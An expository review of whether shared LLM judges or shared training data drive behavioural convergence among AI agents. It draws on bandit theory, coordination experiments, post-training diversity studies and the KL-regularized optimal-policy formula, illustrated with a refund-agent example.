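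Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an observer who can see all the results tries to say which option is better.

Greedy choosers can get stuck on the worse option after a little bad luck. Suppose the better option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the better one has succeeded only 30% of the time so far. As long as the other option's average stays above 30%, nobody tries the better one again, so no new results can correct the mistake.

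Let $w$ be the probability that a group gets stuck on the worse option for good. Monoculture is a single group, so in the long run the observer is misled with probability $w$. With $k$ groups, if even one settles on the better option while others settle on the worse one, the observer gets plenty of data on both and can tell them apart. The observer is misled only if every group gets stuck:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = w \ \text{ under monoculture}, \qquad \Pr(\text{failure}) \le w^k \ \text{ under polyculture}.$$

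If $w$ is 20% and there are three groups, the failure rate drops from 20% to at most 0.8%. The full proof averages over the sample results that everyone starts with, because $w$ depends on them. It shows that, given enough rounds, monoculture always fails more often. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, failures also became rarer as the number of groups rose.

However, polyculture helps the observer more than the choosers. Each group still has a 20% chance of getting stuck, so on average the same share of people end up with the worse option. The choosers benefit only if someone compares the groups and tells them the result.

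Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. Companies such as Google and Netflix show some lower-ranked results to learn about them. Even without that, people with different tastes, or a few who like risk, can explore enough for everyone. A single algorithm could also give uncertain options a bonus, although users might resist this, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform later buyers.

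Pooling also helped in another simulation, in which firms competed for candidates. Firms chose repeatedly from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, and no two could hire the same person in the same round. Polyculture still beat ordinary monoculture, even though competition forced firms to try candidates further down the list. But a monoculture that pooled the firms' initial information lost far less value than either, and it left about as few candidates misjudged as polyculture did.

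The theorem doesn't apply directly to judges. Developers who share a judge still sample their own attempts, so ten training runs are more like ten separate groups than one, and bad luck in one run need not affect the others. But results in the bandit problem are unbiased, so more trials would eventually reveal the better option, whereas a judge that always marks an agent down for asking the customer a question will repeat that error in every trial. The conditions that weaken the theorem's conclusion protect against bad luck, but not against a judge that is consistently wrong.

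### Whether sharing makes agents predictable

The replies so far have been that sharing does little harm. A more positive argument is that common defaults make agents' behaviour easier to predict. Someone who knows how one company's agent handles refunds would know roughly what to expect from another's, and agents from different companies could work together without negotiating every step.

This idea draws on research into focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone involved. If two people have to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking, they often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether language models can do something similar. They put 12 open questions, such as "name a city", to 301 people and 16 models, and measured how often two answers matched:

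| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer will do | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching and worse at differing. Pairs of models that gave similar answers without a reward also tended to match more often in the other two conditions. Similarity therefore helps in some tasks, such as when two agents have to settle on a file format, and hurts in others, such as when one agent is supposed to find what the other missed. Ballestero and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so their experiment can't show whether a shared judge would make models more similar than they already are.

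Agents that are predictable to each other may still puzzle people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on similar games and found that they often matched or beat human players. Models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less. But people did clearly better on one of two sets of questions, because they picked options with cultural meaning while the models tended to pick the middle option. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap, but giving them more time to reason did not.

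Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the human side directly. Many cooperative games have several conventions that work equally well, and an agent trained only to win may settle on one that no person would guess. Hu and Sadigh wrote a convention in plain English and had a language model estimate which actions fitted it. In one version of their method, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

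$$Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid \tau),$$

where $Q$ is the agent's estimate of future reward given what it has seen, $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the language model's advice. In a simple game where one player names a ball and the other picks it up, all ten training runs arrived at the intuitive code.

They then asked ten people to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The maximum score is 25.

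| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained on a written convention that the person had read | 18.7 |
| Agent trained on a written convention that the person had not read | 7.8 |
| Agent trained without a written convention | 9.8 |

The sample is small, but the gap is large, and it comes from people knowing the convention. Training on a convention that the human partner had not read brought no benefit. Agents trained without a convention played well with each other, but people did badly with them. Pairs of these agents from separate training runs averaged 23.8, almost as much as an agent playing with its own copy. Convergence among agents therefore does not by itself make them easy for people to work with.

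These results support publishing conventions more than they support sharing a judge. The language model in Hu and Sadigh's experiment suggested actions rather than scoring them, and much of what a real judge rewards is not written down. The 2026 paper *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* tested when people can anticipate an algorithm, with 1,250 participants and 25 ways of ranking social media posts. Under its theory, people can do so only if the algorithm follows a concept they already have, the concept is a single coherent idea, and they apply it in the same way as the algorithm. A judge that rewards politeness might meet those conditions, but one that rewards a mixture of length, headings and tone probably would not, even if many developers used it.

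### Inspecting and correcting one judge

A shared judge could also make auditing easier. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove under monoculture because outcomes follow directly from one ranking, whereas under polyculture they depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes, but rejects, a similar argument that if every user had a model that behaved differently, regulators would face billions of systems, each with its own ways of failing.

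Neither work tests whether auditors find more faults when there is less to inspect, but the idea is plausible for judges up to a point. An auditor could give a judge pairs of replies that differ only in dialect, and biased scores would be a warning about every agent trained on those scores. The auditor would still have to check the agents, because what they learn also depends on their tasks and starting models. Correcting the judge would not repair agents that had already learned the fault, and no one can recall public weights that developers have downloaded.

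A shared judge is easier to examine once someone suspects it, but agents that all behave alike give people fewer reasons to become suspicious.

A common standard also doesn't require a common judge, since ten different judges could apply the same published rubric. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes a compromise called bounded personalization, in which style and tone vary between users while accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. If developers enforced those rules with a single judge, they would rely on it where an unnoticed error would do the most harm. Using several judges for the common rules and letting style vary would keep the consistency without that risk.

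### When everyone can make the same choice

Many of the replies about hiring depend on exclusivity. A person can't take two full-time jobs, so firms that share a ranking still have to hire different people. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that other settings, such as film awards, lack this feature. Juries can all give their prizes to the same actor, and they would if they all used the same ranking. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture probably does exclude more people than polyculture in that case.

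Training agents is more like giving awards than like hiring, because one developer's use of a strategy doesn't stop others from using it. The main reply to the worry about exclusion therefore doesn't apply, since there is no fixed number of strategies that must survive somewhere. Developers also aren't forced to explore, as firms are when they hire. Hedden and Raghavan say that their theorem gives "a strong reason to favor polyculture" where anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do.

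The bound of 2 limits the firms' losses, but not the harm to people who use several agents. Those people bear most of the harm from a shared judge, and the model does not include them.

### Whether competition keeps agents different

Defenders can reply that companies often have good reasons to differ. Hedden and Raghavan note that viewers would stop watching award shows that all honoured the same actor, and that drug companies avoid chasing the same compound because only one of them can patent it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, turns this into a model. Suppose two producers use the same AI tool to make one of two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2 to the audience. If both make the same kind, they split its value. Without competition, each would always make the more valuable kind. With competition, each makes it with a probability $p$ at which the two kinds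 pay equally well:

$$3\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so } p = \frac{4}{5}.$$

Competition therefore produces some variety, but less than is best for the audience. The total value is 3 if both producers always make the more valuable kind and averages 3.6 when $p$ is 4/5. It would average 3.8 if $p$ were 3/5 for both, and would be 5 if they could agree to make different kinds. Raghavan proves that variety increases with more competitors or a heavier penalty for duplication, but never exceeds the social optimum.

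He also tested the idea with six small language models playing Scattergories, where players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi 3.5 only 68%. With enough rivals, Phi 3.5 did better than Llama because it could produce many different valid answers. Raghavan suspects that Llama's more extensive post-training narrowed its range of answers, though he did not test that. If he is right, developers who choose a judge by how much it improves an agent's single best answer may be giving up variety that would later have been worth money.

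Other evidence suggests that markets can undo early uniformity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. Their choices were almost unanimous on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded.

However, competition can only preserve differences that someone has a reason to want. In Raghavan's example, teachers who use AI to write homework have no reason to avoid setting the same problems as teachers elsewhere, unless solutions circulate online. Advertisers would pay for copy that doesn't sound like their competitors', so competition should keep some variety in style. But a customer who wants a refund doesn't care whether another company's agent would have handled the request the same way.

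Competition also depends on customers having different agents to choose from. Raghavan assumes that users can make a tool's answers more or less varied but can't change the order in which it favours them. If training has made one behaviour extremely rare in every available agent, users can't bring it back by asking for more variety. A developer would have to train an agent differently, and would have a commercial reason to do so only if customers could see what they had been missing.

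## The case that shared training data matter more than shared judges

A shared judge may make very little difference to how similarly agents behave, although its critics and defenders both assume that it matters. Developers train their models on much the same web text, teach them to answer questions using examples written by the same few frontier models, and use similar chat formats. If models are alike for these reasons, ten developers who switched to ten different judges would still end up with similar agents.

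For example, suppose the refund agent's developer first trains it on conversations written by a frontier model that never asks the customer a question. The agent then asks a question in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning covers 1,000 tasks with four attempts each, there is a 67% chance that the agent never asks a question, in which case even a judge that strongly favours questions has none to reward. If the agent had still asked questions in 5% of attempts after training on the examples, the judge would have seen about 200 attempts with a question.

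### Where models lose their variety

Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. Reinforcement learning comes last. Judges mostly influence the last two stages, so any similarity already present after supervised fine-tuning probably has another cause.

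In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers publish a version from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity in meaning above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. Later stages raised the similarity only modestly, and mostly the same questions had the most uniform answers throughout.

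That experiment compared answers from the same model with one another, so it measured diversity collapse rather than convergence. *The One-Word Census* (2026), by Tapan Parikh, comes closer to measuring convergence. It compared the one-word answers of 105 models with those of open models at each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of a model's movement toward the common answers. DPO and reinforcement learning added little, and in Tülu they moved the model slightly away.

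The most detailed study of the stages follows one base model (a model that has had no post-training) along three paths. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters:

- The Think path starts with about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct path takes the fine-tuned Think model and trains it on about 2.2 million more varied examples, including answers from three GPT models.
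- The RL-Zero path skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Path | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
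| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three stages but lost their diversity at different points. Think lost it while imitating two teachers. Instruct's broader examples restored a median of 40% of what Think had lost, but DPO then removed much of it. Both models ended with nearly the same diversity, so the examples affected when it disappeared much more than how much was left. Stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not restore diversity, which suggests that this part of the format was not the cause.

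RL-Zero is limited evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't reduce diversity. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relies largely on answers that a program can check, so it reveals little about judges. The RL-Zero models were also much weaker, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct solutions, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

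Other models lose their variety at a different stage. *The Alignment Tax* (Mingyi Liu, 2026) measured the share of questions for which ten sampled answers overlapped so much in wording that they counted as one. For Zephyr, the share was 0% before post-training, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. It was 0.5% for the finished Tülu 3 but 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, so how the training stages are carried out seems to matter more than which stages are used.

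The training stage at which models start to behave alike doesn't reliably show what caused the similarity. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model all made the trained side dominant, even on topics left out of training. One-sided examples can therefore make a model favor one side, just as a one-sided judge can.

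### What base models already prefer

If web text is the main cause, base models should already have preferences in common. Fortier and colleagues tested this by having three base models complete metaphors after the words "Sure! Happy to help." Each model's favourite image and its frequency were:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
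| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Without the assistant-like opening, the metaphors were more varied. Chat formats may therefore bring out preferences that models already have, even without a judge. But models that share a favourite metaphor don't always give the same answer. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 would both call time a thief in about 65% of paired attempts, while Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 would both call language a bridge in only 12%.

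Fortier and colleagues also tried to change these preferences. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, and it still settled on a favourite image for most topics. Adding one example that used the favourite image raised that image's frequency to between 48% and 92%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept using rivers.

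Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it, and real training sets are much larger and can repeat a pattern many more times. They also found that an image's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict whether a model would favour it, so the link to web text remains a hypothesis.

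Some of the overlap in base models may come from training on other models' outputs. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested whether models could be tricked into giving another model's identity and how closely their answers resembled those of other models. It found signs that most had learned heavily from other models' outputs, base models more so than aligned ones. The similarity test is weaker evidence of copying, because similar answers can also come from shared human sources.

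### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

A story that recurs across language models gives researchers a chance to trace a shared habit to its source. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, 5,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Over half included a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

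These words are rare in published fiction and in web text. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models with public data, and found 78,958 stories in its post-training sets. Only 3,053 of them, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The proportion was 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the preferred answers for DPO and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

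This partly supports the data explanation. The pattern was present in post-training data, and Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models have trained on similar preference data. But simple imitation would produce such stories only about 4% of the time, and the model produced them more than 20 times as often. Preference training may have contributed to the increase, since the proportions were higher in the later stages. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories. They did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, which would have shown whether it needed them to produce the pattern.

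Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe this work as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Their experiments suggest the documents are only part of the explanation, because models began overusing new names when the usual ones were banned. The 3,053 stories may explain why the lighthouse keeper is called Elias, but not why models reuse a few names so often.

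### Fine-tuning can widen as well as narrow

If data determine how varied a model is, more varied data should make it more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two answers in the target data match:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2},$$

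where $q(a)$ and $p(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ from the model and in the data. If people split evenly between two answers and a model splits 90 to 10, $R$ is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64, so the model is too narrow. A value below 1 means that it is too varied.

Researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three social surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. A ratio above 1 meant a model's output was too narrow, and a ratio below 1 meant it was too varied. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too narrow on the surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. With enough examples, the ratios moved toward 1 from both directions. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore make a model's output more or less varied, depending on where the model starts and what it imitates.

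Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$, where the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the data. A related inequality explains why shared data can make models converge. If two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, each have a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the same data, then the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most

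$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2} = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the largest possible difference is 20 percentage points, whatever the models were like before. Models that imitate the same varied data will come to give a similar range of answers, though not always the same answer. But if a few frontier models wrote the examples, that range may be narrow. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers with different training, but this may not help much if the teachers already resemble each other, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found many models do.

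### What alignment adds

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* is an early piece of evidence against the data explanation, because it compares models' outputs with text that they probably trained on. For 742 books, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared reviews from the website Goodreads with reviews that models wrote. They counted the books whose reviews were almost all positive:

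- Human reviews: 2.8% of books
- Llama 2 base model: 5.9%
- Vicuna, which adds supervised fine-tuning to Llama 2: 44.7%
- Llama-2-chat, which adds reinforcement learning from human feedback: 82.1%

The base model was close to the human reviews, so almost all the narrowing happened after pretraining. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning from human feedback does the most harm to diversity. However, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat were trained separately from Llama 2 on different data, so feedback alone may not explain the difference between them. The feedback also came from a reward model trained on human preferences, not from a frontier model that several developers shared.

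Later papers also often identify post-training as the cause. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) describes it as the cause that researchers have identified most consistently. But post-training includes both imitating example answers and training on judges' preferences, so this does not show which of the two is responsible.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages and found that each model's answers continued to move closer in meaning to the other's during preference optimization. However, one lab trained both models with similar recipes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.4 between forecasts by different model families, which it attributes to pretraining. It also found that DPO raised the correlation between forecasts sampled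 from the same model, so both explanations may be partly right.

The best evidence for a judge's influence concerns brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that models usually answer "Nike" when asked to name a running shoe brand, but choose Brooks when asked to recommend one. Across 102 models, the brand most often recommended differed from the brand most often named in 26 of 42 categories. In three open training pipelines, DPO moved models toward the recommended brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. But among 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, Parikh found only three preferred answers that named the recommended brand, so the model is very unlikely to have copied its choices from explicit examples.

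GPT-4o rated all of Tülu 3's preference data. Where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model had different favourite brands, DPO moved Tülu 8 points toward GPT-4o's favourite, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, so the match is approximate. However, the smaller Olmo 3 model moved 24 points toward the common picks and Tülu only 11, even though half of Olmo 3's pairs had no judge. This counts against a simple explanation based on judges.

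### Why the causes are hard to separate

A developer who uses a frontier model as a judge often trains on its text as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes stronger models as a source of example answers, preference data and checks on answers during reinforcement learning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), strong teacher models wrote and ranked the outputs used to train Zephyr. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained to imitate answers from GPT models, and then trained partly on preferences that a GPT model had judged.

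Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, a competitor, had Claude write out reasoning that could serve as training data and also had it act as a reward model, grading answers against rubrics. If the allegation is true and DeepSeek's models resemble Claude, either use could explain the resemblance.

Even a single preference pair combines the effects of the judge and the training data. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. Another model usually wrote that answer, and training on the pair can also pass on features that GPT-4o ignored. But a different judge would have chosen different text. Judges can also affect models indirectly. If a chatbot learned a habit from its judge and the chatbot's answers then became training data, later models could pick up the habit without using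 that judge.

### What should happen if only the judge changes

None of these studies replaced one judge with another while leaving everything else the same. Suppose two developers with different base models train agents on the same examples and with the same judge. The two explanations predict different results if the developers then change one thing and repeat the training:

| Change | If data matter more | If judges matter more |
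|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses a different judge | The agents stay about as alike as before | Each agent moves toward its own judge's preferences, so they become less alike |
| Each developer uses different examples | The agents become less alike | The agents stay alike wherever the judge has a strong preference |

Both explanations could be right, because the judge may matter more for behaviours that the agents already try occasionally, and the training examples may matter more for those they almost never try.

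If replacing the judge changed nothing, that wouldn't prove that data matter more, because the two judges might score the behaviour in question the same way. The developers would need judges that score it differently. These should be possible to find, because reward models differ in the values they score highly. The second experiment has the same problem, because examples from another frontier model may be too similar to the original ones to count as different data. A fair test might need examples written by people.

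## When a common reward pulls different models together

If training includes a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the policy that perfect training would produce. That policy depends on the policy before reinforcement learning, the judge's scores and the strength of the penalty, so the formula predicts what should happen when only the judge changes. Two developers who share a judge have the same scores but usually start from different policies.

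### The best policy under a penalty

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, $r(y)$ the judge's score for an output $y$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the average score minus the KL penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

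where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rests on an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

$$\beta \log Z - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

We can check this by substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the right-hand side and collecting terms. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So $J(\pi)$ can't exceed $\beta \log Z$, and it reaches that value only when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

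Training therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends on its score. An extra point makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as likely at $\beta = 0.25$.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes $Z$. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

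The left-hand side is the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$. If developers A and B use the same judge and the same $\beta$, the last term is the same for both, so it disappears when B's equation is subtracted from A's:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*_A(y_1)}{\pi^*_A(y_2)} - \log \frac{\pi^*_B(y_1)}{\pi^*_B(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref},A}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref},A}(y_2)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref},B}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref},B}(y_2)}.$$

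Training does not change the difference in log-odds between the two models. They can still come to behave alike, but only because both put most of their probability on the same high-scoring outputs. Their original differences then concern outputs that neither produces often.

### Two models and three strategies

Suppose two developers each train a refund agent that can start by checking the payment log (X), asking the customer a question (Y) or passing the case to a human colleague (Z). Before reinforcement learning, model A chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and model B with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

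The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.50. It would be 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never chose the same strategy. The formula gives these distances after training:

| Judge's scores | Distance at β = 1 | Distance at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judge: one point for Y | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Shared judge: one point each for X and Z | 0.62 | 0.71 |
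| Separate judges: A's gives a point for Y, B's for Z | 0.74 | 0.98 |

When the shared judge rewards only Y and $\beta$ is 0.25, both models choose Y 96% of the time. But A is still six times as likely to choose X as Z, and B is still six times as likely to choose Z as X. This matters to someone who uses a second agent as a backup. If customers can't be reached and the agents fall back on X and Z in their old proportions, the distance between them jumps to 0.71. (A real agent might not keep those proportions, since an instruction not to contact the customer changes the prompt.)

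When the shared judge rewards X and Z equally, the models move apart, because training removes the one strategy they used equally often. But the chance that an attempt by A matches an attempt by B rises slightly, from 21% to 24%. A study would therefore find slight convergence if it counted matches, but divergence if it measured total variation.

Separate judges that reward different strategies most highly drive the models almost completely apart. But two separate judges that both rewarded Y would have exactly the same effect as one shared judge that did. Models come together when their judges all give the highest reward to the same single strategy. Sharing a judge guarantees that the models are rewarded in the same way, but if that judge rewards several strategies equally, it can leave the models further apart than they were.

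A shared judge with a single favourite may still not bring models closer together if they start too far apart. Suppose the judge rewards only X, but B learned from its training examples to choose X once in 10,000 attempts, Y 40% of the time and Z 60%. At $\beta = 0.25$, training with the judge raises A's use of X to 99% but B's to only 0.5%, so the distance between them grows from 0.60 to 0.98. At $\beta = 0.1$, B chooses X 69% of the time and the distance shrinks to 0.31. Whether data or judges matter more therefore depends partly on the size of each effect. A judge can override what a model learned from its data only if the difference in scores, divided by $\beta$, is larger than the model's starting preference.

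### How closely real training follows the formula

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested the formula by training copies of a small model on different rewards, then predicting what training on a combination of those rewards would produce. The predicted policies achieved most of the reward gain that actual training did, and the errors were often about as large as the difference between two training runs on the same reward. This makes the formula a reasonable guide, though Hamidieh and colleagues note that imperfect optimization and limited model capacity can keep a policy from reaching the exact optimum.

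Another of their results suggests that changing the judge may change a model less than expected. They trained 20 models on different automatic rewards, for qualities such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary. The resulting changes in the models' probabilities varied in only about half as many independent ways as the rewards did. All 20 started from the same model, which may be why the changes had so much in common.

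The formula doesn't cover training without a KL penalty, and Karouzos and colleagues say the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had none. Without the penalty, any policy that always produces a top-scoring output is optimal. If one output scores highest, all models should end up producing it, provided they sample it often enough to learn from it. If several outputs tie for the top score, the objective doesn't determine how often a model produces each one.

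The starting policy probably still matters in practice. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, learning from a model's own attempts favours solutions close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. In its analysis of idealized learning, the log-odds of two outcomes change in proportion to the difference in their rewards. If so, two models trained with the same judge for the same length of time would again keep their original difference in log-odds, and longer training would have the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.

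### Why one answer tends to win

Whether a shared judge makes different models behave alike depends on how often it scores one kind of answer above all others. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with the standard objective usually concentrates a model's output on one kind of answer. They show that this loss of variety can happen even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization, because the best policy under the objective is itself narrow, although researchers often treat the loss as a flaw in how training works.

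Part of the reason is that small differences in score become enormous differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, an advantage of 0.1 points makes an output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. A judge that scores two strategies almost equally therefore has the same effect as one that scores them far apart. This probably makes convergence more likely with language-model judges than with programs that mark answers right or wrong, which give every correct answer the same score.

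Exact ties don't produce variety either. If two outputs have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$, so a correct but unusual solution remains less likely than a common one with the same score.

When the rarer of two good outputs scores higher, $\beta$ determines which one the model produces more often. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output scores 0.75 and a rarer one scores 1. The best policy produces the common output more often when $\beta$ is above about 0.13 and the rarer one more often when $\beta$ is below that. Two developers with the same judge and the same starting model could therefore train models that produce different outputs most often, just because they set the penalty differently.

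*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that every output the reference policy could produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be so small that nobody will ever see the output. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if all the high-scoring outputs have a high probability, which is closer to what users would notice.

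In a small experiment on ties, they also asked a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the standard training runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had already favoured. The formula predicts that the original ratio of 1s to 2s should stay the same, so it doesn't explain the runs that settled on 2, which were probably due to chance events during training. Two developers could therefore start from the same model, use the same judge, which rates two actions equally, and still end up with agents that always act differently.

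### The pull of familiar text

Raters can also break ties by preferring text that seems familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. People tended to rate the answer that a base model found more probable as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did.

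Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and an answer that was three times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes nine times as likely. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their bias.

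Zhang and colleagues' formula describes a single model. When two developers share a judge, the judge's preference for familiar options becomes part of the score for both models and can break ties between options. In the refund example, suppose the judge gives X and Z one point each but adds half a point to X for seeming more familiar. With that half point, the distance between the models at $\beta = 0.25$ is 0.43 instead of 0.71, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.04.

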